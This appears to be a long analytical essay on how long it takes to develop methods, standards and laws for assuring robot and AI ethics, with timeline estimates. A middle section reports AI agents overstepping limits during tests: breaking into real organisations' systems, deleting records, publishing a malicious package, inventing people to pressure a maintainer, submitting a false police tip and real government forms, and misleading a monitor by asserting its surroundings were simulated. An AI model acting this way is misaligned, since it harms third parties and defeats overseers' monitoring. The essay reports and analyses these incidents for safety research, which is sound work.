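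There is also less data on human performance to compare the robot with. Human drivers have a known crash rate, but no national database records how often nurses mishandle a patient's refusal to take a pill. Porter and colleagues expect such baselines to be scarce, and consider it an open question how to measure psychological harm or a loss of autonomy.

### A claim, an argument and some evidence

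An assurance case lets people combine evidence that no single test could supply. For the pill robot, the main claim might be that it responds acceptably when a patient on a particular ward, who is able to make the decision, refuses a medicine. The argument is that this will be true if the robot notices refusals, it follows the hospital's rule about them, that rule is good, and staff will correct the robot's mistakes. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence.

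| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot notices a refusal | Recordings of 3,000 refusals, including mumbled and silent ones | A group of patients missing from the recordings |
| It follows the hospital's rule | A model checker's proof about the decision software | An update since the proof |
| The rule is a good one | Agreement among patients, relatives, nurses and doctors | An affected group that nobody consulted |
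| Staff correct mistakes | Decision logs and monthly reviews | Nurses too busy to read the logs |

The last column is as useful as the evidence, because the hospital can use it to decide when to stop relying on the case. An assurance case takes time to put together. An engineer may finish the proof in a week, but consulting the patients takes much longer, and the hospital has to watch the staff at work for months.

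Researchers at the University of York have long worked on this method. In the 1990s they developed Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing claims and evidence as a branching diagram. In the ethics version by Porter and colleagues, a team fills in three tables with the benefits, risks and limits on freedom that each group of people can expect. The team then looks for unfair combinations, such as a group that bears some of the risk and gains nothing. If the team can't remove them, Porter and colleagues assume that using the machine would be unacceptable.

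Representatives of the affected groups then discuss what remains with a team of specialists, and adjust the plan until everyone can accept it. In the robotaxi example, they might ask for public monitoring of air quality and retraining for taxi drivers. Porter and colleagues recommend including an independent participant, such as an ethicist, so that the richest and loudest participants don't decide the outcome. I doubt a city could do this properly in less than several months, and another city would have to repeat much of it.

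York's researchers have since extended the work. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) applies the argument to AI voice agents in healthcare, which is closer to real use than a hypothetical taxi service. *Fair by design* (2024) takes a related approach, using an assurance case to argue that a medical decision-support system is fair. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) then sets out a "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" argument for a whole AI system. The argument covers the technology as well as the people and organisations around it, according to the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025).

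That is good progress for three years. But Porter and colleagues said the main practical limitation of their method was the lack of clearly defined measurements, and a better structure for the argument doesn't provide those.

### Ethical risk assessment and decision logs

Ethical risk assessment needs less evidence, so a robot maker can start at once. The British standard BS 8611 adapts a routine from safety engineering, in which designers list the ways a product could do harm, judge how serious each one is, and change the design to reduce the harm. *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) lists deception, loss of privacy, addiction and unemployment among the hazards the standard covers.

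One hazard of the pill robot is that a patient might confide in it without realising that it emails the doctor. The designers could have the robot explain this before the first dose. They could ask patients a week later what they remember, and change the explanation if most have forgotten it. A small team could probably do this within a few weeks.

BS 8611's weakness is that it offers guidance without setting a pass mark, so no robot can fail. An assessment also covers only the hazards that somebody thinks of. *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (Winfield, 2019) linked the new ethical standards to a growing awareness of how robots and AI could affect society, but worked examples took longer to appear. Winfield's university lists an assessment of smart robot toys from 2022 and one of a hospital disinfection robot from 2023, six and seven years after the standard came out. Companies may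 have done others without publishing them.

Decision logs can reduce some of the guesswork by recording what the robot did. A useful log would include the sensor readings, the options the robot evaluated, the rule or score that decided between them, the software version, and any advice from a person. Investigators could trace the Austin bus incident to a remote assistant because they knew the car's query and the assistant's reply. Without a record of that exchange, they might have blamed the car's cameras.

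A hospital with good logs could search for every refused pill instead of waiting for complaints, which would shorten the trial considerably. But a log of everything that happens in an old person's bedroom is a serious invasion of privacy. If the robot uses a neural network, the reason for a decision may still be unclear even when the log records the network's inputs and outputs.

### From first draft to force

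Even a method that works isn't much use to a regulator until a standard or law specifies how to apply it. Winfield and Jirotka describe how ethical principles lead to standards, which lead to regulation. The table shows how long some of these steps have taken, or will take if the planned dates hold.

| Standard or law | Work began | Available or in force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, safety of personal care robots | About 2006 | February 2014 | About 8 |
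| BS 8611, ethical design of robots | 2010, with the principles it incorporates | April 2016 | 5 to 6 |
| IEEE 7000, ethics in system design | June 2016 | September 2021 | 5 |
| IEEE 7001, transparency | December 2016 | March 2022 | 5 |
| IEEE 7003, algorithmic bias | February 2017 | January 2025 | 8 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | April 2021 | January 2027 | 6 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | August 2027 or August 2028 | 6 to 7 |
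| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | June 2019 | January 2021 | 1.6 |
| UN regulation on automated driving in general | June 2019 | January 2027 at the earliest | At least 7.5 |

Most of these took between five and eight years. UN Regulation 157 took less time, but it initially covered only cars keeping to their lane on motorway-type roads at up to 60 km/h, with a driver ready to take over. Its drafters could also build on the work of a UN group that had been working on automated steering since 2015. Counting from then, the regulation took about six years.

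The general UN rules have taken much longer. The countries involved agreed a framework in June 2019, and their working party approved a draft in January 2026. A new UN regulation usually takes at least six months to enter into force after the final vote, so these rules couldn't have applied before 2027. Waymo had already opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation is due to require some machines that learn or act autonomously to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. That covers part of what a decision log needs, but a robot that politely nags a patient may never make a decision that the law counts as a safety decision.

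The AI Act shows that a law can be ready before the methods it depends on. Its duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late.

Standards also need work after publication. BSI, the British standards body, revised BS 8611 in 2023, seven years after the first edition. Most of the standards in the table are voluntary, so a robot maker can ignore them unless a law or a customer requires them. Winfield and Jirotka point out that governments can require them without passing a law, by buying only from companies that comply. A health service could do this for care robots fairly quickly.

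### A rough estimate

Lead time is the time needed to research a method, agree on a standard or rule, and collect evidence about an actual robot. How long each takes depends on the problem.

| Kind of problem | Research | Standard or rule | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear rule, such as stopping for a school bus | None | 1.5 to 2 years | Under 1 year | 2 to 3 years |
| A familiar harm from a new kind of robot | None | 5 to 8 years | 1 to 2 years | 6 to 10 years |
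| A disputed judgement, such as when to accept a refusal | 3 to 11 years | 5 to 8 years | 1 to 2 years | 9 to 21 years |

The estimate for the clear rule is based on the fast UN regulation and the ten weeks of bus encounters. The middle row uses the more typical standards and assumes that evidence is gathered about as fast as Waymo's fleet can now gather it. A new kind of robot would start with a much smaller fleet, so gathering statistics about deaths could take far longer.

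The research figures for disputed judgements are the weakest. The three-year figure is the time between York's first ethics argument and its 2025 successor. The eleven-year figure is the time between Winfield's first experiments with an ethical robot in 2014 and his statement in 2025 that no ethical robot had left the laboratory. Neither project is finished, since York still needs measurements and ethical robots still need trials in ordinary use. The upper limit could therefore be well above 21 years, or there may be no method that everyone accepts.

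Other errors also make the time needed look shorter than it is. The table of standards includes only projects that are finished or nearly finished, so it leaves out the drafts that committees abandon. A published standard may also turn out not to work, and then some of the research has to start again.

Some errors make the estimate too long. Adding the three parts assumes that each begins when the last one ends, but a committee can write a draft while researchers are still testing the method, and a hospital can collect logs before either has finished. If half of the standards work overlapped with the research, the bottom row would fall to about 6–17 years. AI could also shorten the research, for example by searching for conflicts between rules or sorting thousands of recorded refusals. It would help less with the consultation, because patients and nurses would still need time to decide what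 they think.

A disaster might speed up the political process, though perhaps by less than people expect. The Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in July 1988. A public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore platforms in 1990, and the regulations requiring them came into force in May 1993, almost five years after the explosion, even though other British industries had already been using safety cases.

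## Is the behaviour of AI software the more urgent problem?

It may be years before hospitals have robots that decide what to do when a patient refuses a pill, and developing a way to assure those decisions could take one or two decades. AI software is already in use. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Companies also use software agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. A funder with a fixed budget could reasonably ask why any of it should go to robots before this software behaves properly.

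### What software agents have done

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it searched its own test records and published what it found. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude, during tests of its hacking skill, got into real organisations' computer systems without permission. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online.

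- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The site hosting it removed it in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
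- An unreleased research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task.

When Anthropic reported the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. By September it had changed its mind, calling the incidents "serious" and concluding that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. It also found no sign that the models had coordinated, pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did, and it thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody asks Claude to attack anything. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it has given the evaluator METR wide access for an independent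 investigation.

Other companies' models have done similar things. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs of models from both companies. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious one, it tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project, and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the internet access in these tests was deliberate, so a configuration mistake can't account for what happened.

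Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed that test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This wide gap suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how a company trains its model.

The cases Anthropic published in October did less damage, but they are closer to everyday office work. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form as a witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area at the time. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but didn't explicitly prohibit submitting forms, according to Mint's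 *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. In another test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the copy failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the break-ins. The police site had intercepted the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Both judgements seem fair, since the tip did little harm, but only because the spam filter happened to catch it.

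None of these agents had a body, but a company still lost records, and a stranger was pressured by people who didn't exist. A software agent can also have physical effects through anyone who acts on what it writes. If a detective had believed the tip, officers might have gone to the street it named and questioned an innocent person.

### Robots and software compared

The figures below come from different years and measure different things, so they indicate orders of magnitude at best.

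| Measure | AI software | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Over 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT (OpenAI) | About 51,000 driverless Waymo rides a day in California (Hubbard), plus everyone on the streets |
| Severity of harm | Stolen data and deleted records (Anthropic) | Injury or death: 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles (Waymo) |
| Reversibility | Mixed: backups can restore records, but nobody can recall leaked data | Low for injuries |
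| Speed of spread | 15 systems installed a malicious package that was online for under an hour (Anthropic) | An update reached 3,067 cars in under two weeks (Waymo), but new machines take years to build |
| Ease of detection | 72 days to find the false police tip (CBS News) | About two months to find the school bus fault (Waymo) |

People are exposed to AI software far more than to robots, though most of that exposure carries little risk, such as asking a chatbot for a soup recipe. The figure for robots understates exposure, because nobody counts the pedestrians and cyclists a robotaxi passes.

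The severity row understates the harm software can do. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Whatever the court decides, a program that only produces text can affect whether someone lives. A robot can still injure a person much more directly.

The detection row is the most surprising. The dates in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* show that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, about ten weeks after the model sent it. Waymo took nearly as long to find a fault that made its cars drive past school buses in broad daylight. But a bus camera or a bystander may record what a car does wrong in public, so people other than the operator can find out. Philadelphia's police had the false tip in their records but didn't know what it was until Anthropic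 told them.

Software agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, but the sheer number of records makes mistakes hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs but missed a set that included the Opus 4.6 break-in. The break-in happened in January, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which would take one person about 52 years to review at one minute each, eight hours a day, every day. Claude reviewed them and found nothing else as severe as the break-in.

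A model that monitors another model can be misled by what that model writes. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its break-in, because Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. When a robot harms someone, the victim or a nearby camera can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the robot's own explanation.

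### Putting software first

One argument that AI software is the more urgent problem is the number of people it affects. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. At a hypothetical failure rate of one in a thousand, the chatbot would handle these conversations badly for about 1,200 people every week. No care robot on the market makes judgements about people's welfare on anything like this scale.

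AI software is also causing harm now, while the harm from household robots is mostly a forecast. Software agents have already damaged real systems, so assurance is already needed for them, as it is for robotaxis, but not yet for robots that would look after people at home.

Software is also gaining autonomy faster. The runs in which Claude broke into outside systems each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, with no human input along the way. A robotaxi, by contrast, will stop and contact a remote assistant about a dark traffic light. METR had already found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about five times as fast as the equivalent measure for Tesla's self-driving. In November 2026, METR reported that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8),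 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Those scores measure capability rather than autonomy, and a company can still supervise a very capable model closely. But a more capable model can do more before it needs help, which gives the company a reason to let it work alone for longer.

Another reason to focus on AI software is that better judgement in general-purpose models could also improve the robots they control, to the extent that it carries over to physical action.

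### Not leaving robots until later

People who would put robots first usually begin with injury. A stronger version of the argument is that AI software's mistakes are more likely to be stopped before they harm anyone. A spam filter caught the false tip. The site that hosted the malicious package took it down within the hour, and the attack on the software project failed. These protections aren't reliable, as the 15 systems that installed the package show, but people have built many of them over the decades because humans also send false tips and write malicious code. A patient whom a robot is lifting out of bed has no comparable protection, because nobody has time to intervene if the robot lets go.

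Robots and software can both affect people who never agreed to be involved, which weakens the case for treating robots as more urgent on grounds of consent. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with robotaxis, and the companies that Claude broke into hadn't agreed to take part in a test. The companies can at least defend themselves somewhat by fixing weak points in their systems, while pedestrians can do little about how easily their bodies are injured.

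The slow replacement of hardware matters most for timing. A developer can correct a chatbot for everyone within days. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old. Robotaxis cover more miles and will wear out sooner, but a poor physical design could still be in service years after its maker recognises the problem. No software update can put a steering wheel into Tesla's Cybercab or make a light humanoid strong enough to hold up someone who is falling. Research that affects a robot's body therefore has to be ready by the time engineers settle the design, which may be several years before anyone buys the robot.

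Robot ethics also gets less attention than the behaviour of AI software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google must make their models behave well to keep their customers, and they have the money to work on this. Winfield described machine ethics as basic research by a very small community. Another researcher may therefore make more difference working on robots, even if the problem affects fewer people at present.

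On balance, AI software deserves most of the effort, because it affects many more people today and experiments on it are much faster. A laboratory can replay a software agent's decision hundreds of times in an afternoon, while a hospital might need 30 weeks to observe 3,000 pill refusals. Researchers should therefore study the problems that robots and software share in software first, without postponing work on the problems that only robots have.

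### Research that serves both

Anthropic's incidents show several of the problems that AI software shares with robots. One is how to write down what a machine should do. Haiku 4.5's instructions prohibited destructive content, and whoever wrote them presumably thought this covered the dangerous cases. A ban on submitting forms would have stopped the false tip, but it would also stop an agent from booking a train. A better rule would prohibit inventing facts for people who may rely on them, and a care robot that emails a doctor needs that rule just as much.

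Another problem is recognising when a rule applies. Mythos 5 kept concluding that the companies weren't real; it didn't argue that attacking real ones was acceptable. In Anthropic's replays, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This should worry robot makers, because a robot in someone's home rarely gets unambiguous evidence. A patient who pushes a cup away may be refusing the medicine or may just want to sit up first.

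Anthropic suspects that training contributed to this. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is uncertain may tend to conclude that it is in one. Robot developers also train in simulation, because falls there do no damage. Nobody has shown that a robot's planning model has the same tendency, but testers could look for it by giving a robot conflicting cues about whether a person in a mock kitchen is real.

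In the same investigation, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual results from the incident, without the hours of work that had led up to them. These copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Similarly, a robot could ask a second copy of its model, one that hasn't been trying to finish the task, whether the patient has refused. This idea is promising and would be easy to try, though the second copy would still depend on the robot's cameras.

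Machines also need to learn to stop when they can't complete a task. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction in such situations instead of stopping. One remedy is to train a model on tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and reward it only for accepting failure. When Anthropic made Mythos 5, it trained one version with some early exercises of this kind and one without. It worried that the exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable, so it released that version. It now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning,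 where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

Robot makers will face the same temptation. A robot that keeps asking whether it should continue is tiresome, and customers may prefer one that does the chores without asking. Willingness to stop is also not enough on its own. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after it had been unable to abort its task, so designers also have to give robots a way to abort. Even the research model that stopped by itself is less reassuring than it looked in July, because it carried on in most replays.

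Stopping safely is mostly a problem for robots. A software agent that gives up usually leaves a half-finished file, but a robot lifting someone from a bath can't simply switch off, and a car that stops in front of an ambulance makes things worse. A robot needs a safe way to stop from every position it can get into, and those positions depend on its body, its load and who is standing nearby. Software research won't provide this, or establish how hard a gripper may press on an old woman's arm.

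Restricting where a machine operates works for both robots and AI software, but it is easier with software. A company can disconnect a test computer completely, but it can't keep a robot away from the people it works among. After the October cases, Anthropic cut back live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic also said that alignment training alone might not be enough. California similarly barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

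### Near-term and long-term concerns

Arguments about whether to work on robots or software often turn into an older dispute about near-term and long-term AI. Seth Baum, in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), called the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists want to focus on AI that exists or soon will, and some regard worries about superintelligence as a distraction. Futurists want to focus on AI that could transform the world, and some think its dangers are far greater than any others. Baum thought this was the wrong dispute to have, and proposed that both sides unite around building AI for the benefit of society, in opposition to people who build it mainly out of intellectual interest.

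Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the related argument in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that separating near-term from long-term concerns is a mistake, and that researchers should pay more attention to the connections between them. Norms for logging a care robot's decisions, for instance, might later help people oversee far more capable machines.

The following year, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the terms themselves. They argued that people use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things at once:

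- capabilities, meaning whether the concern is about today's AI or something much more advanced
- impacts, meaning whether the effects are immediate or far in the future
- certainty, meaning how well people understand the problem
- extremity, meaning how large the harm could be

Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near-term on one and long-term on another. They illustrate the confusion this causes with the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Much of the disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. People made a similar mistake about robots whenever they assumed that a problem wasn't urgent because it wasn't expected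 soon.

Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote about AI in general, but their scheme sorts the questions about robots quite well.

| Question | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a robotaxi wait for a school bus? | Current | Immediate | High | A child's death, with the same fault in every car |
| When should a care robot accept a refused pill? | Somewhat beyond robots on sale | Immediate, once robots are in use | Medium | Serious for some patients |
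| Will people who rely on robots lose the habit of making moral decisions? | Current or slightly better | Over decades | Low | Mild for each person, but possibly for millions |
| Would a conscious robot deserve moral concern? | Far more advanced | Far in the future | Very low | Possibly enormous |

Someone who calls the refused pill a long-term problem might mean that no such robot is on sale, or that nobody knows the right answer. Watching the market makes sense in the first case, but in the second it makes sense to start looking for the answer, because releasing a new robot won't provide it.

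Prunkl and Whittlestone also warned that simply dividing issues into near-term and long-term leads researchers to overlook the lasting effects of today's systems, such as the one in the third row. They wanted more work on what different sectors might look like in five to ten years. A robot standard takes about that long to write, so a committee that starts now is writing for that period.

None of the four dimensions covers lead time, so the scheme can help a funder decide which problems matter but not when to start working on them.

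Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested one of the presentists' main complaints in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In their survey experiments, 10,800 people read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't settle whether long-term work takes money or researchers away from present problems, which is the more important question for a small field like machine ethics.

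The incidents of 2026 have made the old division between near-term and long-term concerns even harder to maintain. An AI escaping its test environment used to be a standard example of a long-term concern, but models have now done this, with immediate effects and a detailed written record. Under Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme, it is near-term in capabilities, impacts and certainty, and the damage so far has been moderate. But Anthropic called the incidents "warning shots" and cited the difficulty of testing models before release as one reason to pace the development of the most advanced AI. It based this conclusion about future systems on what current ones had done.

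Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. A slowdown wouldn't change the robots already on the road, but it would probably also delay robots run by the most capable models, giving researchers more time to work out how to assure them.

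## Which questions should be researched first when the date is uncertain?

Even if AI companies agreed to slow down, nobody would know how many years that left for research on robots. Researchers and funders still have to decide what to start this year. The basic rule is a subtraction:

latest start = date of need − lead time

If home robots will need a method in 2034 and the method takes seven years to develop, the work has to start by 2027. This calculation depends on knowing the date, but forecasts of robot autonomy have been wrong by eight years or more, some too early and others too late. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), recommends planning with the whole range of credible dates. He compares people who pick the date that suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

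### How likely a method is to be late

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that people will need a method is 10% by year 3, 50% by year 8 and 90% by year 20, rising in a straight line between those points. The remaining 10% is the chance that the need comes after year 20 or never. Suppose also that the method has a lead time of seven years.

If work starts today, the method will be ready in year 7. The chance of needing it by year 3 is 10%, and this rises by 8 percentage points a year until year 8, so the chance of being late is 10 + (4 × 8), or 42%. If work starts in five years, the method will be ready in year 12. The chance of needing it by year 8 is 50%, and this rises by only about 3.3 points a year afterwards, so the chance of being late is 50 + (4 × 3.3), or about 63%.

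Waiting one year would raise the chance of being late from 42% to 50%, which is more than any of the next four years would add. A planner who looked only at the middle date, year 8, would miss this, because subtracting seven years seems to leave a year to spare.

Waiting also lengthens the gap, the time that robots spend in use without the method. The gap is about 1.2 years if work starts today and 3.9 years if it starts in five years, averaged over every possible date and counted as zero when the method is ready in time. (This average is the area under the probability curve up to the year when the method is ready.) The five-year wait therefore makes the chance of being late about 1.5 times as large, but more than triples the expected gap.

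The lead time is also uncertain, and for disputed judgements, such as when a robot should accept someone's refusal to take a pill, it is probably between nine and 21 years. With the same range of dates, work started today would have a 53% chance of finishing late if it took nine years and at least a 90% chance if it took 21. Researchers will probably finish late whatever they do, but they can still affect the length of the delay.

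### Reasons to start early

Some steps can't begin until others end. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey's structure has to be finished before the next is started. He was less certain of this reason for starting early than of his others, partly because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Robot standards provide better evidence for it. Most of the relevant ones took five to eight years, and a committee can't write a standard for measuring psychological harm until somebody finds a way to measure it. Extra money would speed this up only a little.

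A small field also gains from an early start because it has to train people. A doctoral student who starts on machine ethics next autumn won't finish until about 2031. Ord estimated that an hour spent early on bringing others into a cause could produce a hundred hours of work later. That figure is optimistic for an academic subject, but early recruiting does produce more work than it takes.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that uncertainty about the date is a reason to prepare for early dates. An extra year of work adds more if the need comes soon than if it comes late, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of a little extra work is then inversely proportional to the total.

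The paper compares safety work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in the 50 years after that. With median estimates from colleagues, the first model gave

value of early-date work ÷ value of later-date work = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

The 0.22 means the early date was about a fifth as likely as the later one. The 1.5 reflects the assumption that researchers would have a better idea of what would help if the date was near. The 10 means the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. A second model assumed that work today attracts more work tomorrow. It gave 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, where the 3 is the ratio of the work already done on the two problems. This favours the later date by about 1.5 to 1.

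The estimates came from five to eight people, who disagreed widely. Their values for the figure of 10 ranged from 1.4 to 30, and Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's estimates could reverse the answer. The paper's modest conclusion, that neither kind of work is worth vastly more than the other, is the safest. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that later dates give people time to build up resources and understanding, but finds that direct work on preventing an AI takeover probably still achieves most when the date is closer to two years away than ten.

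### Reasons to wait

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People can't see distant problems clearly, so they may work on the wrong part of a problem or do work that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research on a distant risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. Veruggio's group had a similar worry in 2006, when it looked only a decade ahead.

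Better tools can also make early work obsolete. A general-purpose model can now recognise a cigarette, which would have taken special programming in a robot of the 2010s. The Andersons' work on how a patient's welfare can conflict with the patient's autonomy has lasted better, because that conflict doesn't depend on the technology. Early research on what a robot should do is therefore more likely to stay useful than early research on how to build it.

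Waiting for better tools rarely gets the method finished sooner, though. A five-year wait would bring the finish forward only if it cut the seven-year lead time to less than two years, and the standard alone is likely to take five years. Waiting may save money, but researchers who start now can also adopt better tools when they appear.

The British standard on ethical design, BS 8611, shows that early work can remain useful even when it later needs revision. BSI decided to revise the standard because new types of robots had appeared since 2016 and brought new ethical hazards. The committee couldn't have foreseen all of these hazards, but the revision mainly updated one table and two clauses, and robot makers had a guide to use in the meantime.

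The robots may also never arrive. In the worked example, there is a 10% chance that nobody needs the method within 20 years and a 42% chance that the method is late even if work starts today. The 10% chance would justify withholding funds only if the funder considered wasted salaries much worse than unprotected patients.

### The cost of changing things later

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the underlying problem in 1980. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

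Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that researchers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply, keep several options open, and be wary of large, specialised systems that take years to build. A robot maker could apply this advice by fitting enough memory for a detailed log before anyone has agreed what the log should contain. The memory costs little now but would be very expensive to add to a hundred thousand finished robots.

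The law can also keep early designs in use. In the EU, makers of high-risk AI inside regulated products won't have to meet the AI Act's main duties until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026). *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that systems already on the market by then need not comply unless someone significantly modifies them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Soares that this gives companies an incentive to sell their riskiest systems early. A hospital robot that went on sale in July 2028 might therefore avoid the duties for as long as it worked, unless a software update counted as a significant modification.

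The dilemma is worse for some robots than for others. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, finds that regulators have coped well when a new technology causes harm in familiar ways, or when a few competent organisations run the whole system and build caution into it, as in civil aviation. They have struggled when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour, or when the technology is hard to define.

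Robotaxis resemble the easier cases. They cause harm mostly by hitting or obstructing people, and a few companies control every car. A regulator can learn from their mistakes and still correct them, though the school bus investigation shows how slow this can be. Home robots are closer to the difficult cases, because they can do many things in private and their owners will find their own uses for them. An old man may rely on his robot for company, and his neighbours may stop visiting before anyone has measured the effect.

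### Where models of existential risk don't fit

Ord and Cotton-Barratt wrote about threats to humanity's survival. Much of their reasoning also applies to robots, since the dates are uncertain, the field is small and nobody knows how hard the hardest problems are. But some of it depends on features of those threats that robots don't share.

A method for preventing a single catastrophe is useless if it arrives afterwards. In the Forethought version of *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers writing a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at 1 in 5, so he reduces the book's expected value by 20%. A late method for care robots, by contrast, would still protect every patient from then on. Missing the date also does less harm at first, when only a few hundred of the robots are in use.

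Cotton-Barratt's models also measure effort but set no minimum time for solving a problem, so doubling a problem's funding makes it more likely to be solved, however soon the deadline. But if a method takes seven years because patients, nurses and committees need that long, no amount of money will make it ready for robots that arrive in year 5.

An early date is also more likely in the worked example than it seemed for human-level AI. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought human-level AI was unlikely within 20 years, so the argument for preparing for it depended on how few people were doing so. In the worked example, the need has a 50% chance of arising before year 8 and a 40% chance of arising between year 8 and year 20, so the early period is 1.25 times as likely. If the field stays the same size, researchers would have done 2.8 times as much new work by year 14, the middle of the later period,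 as by year 5. Multiplying these two ratios gives 3.5 in favour of the early period, even without assuming that researchers can see it more clearly. The second model gives 1.25 if both periods have received equal attention so far. The models disagreed about human-level AI, but both favour preparing for early dates for these robots.

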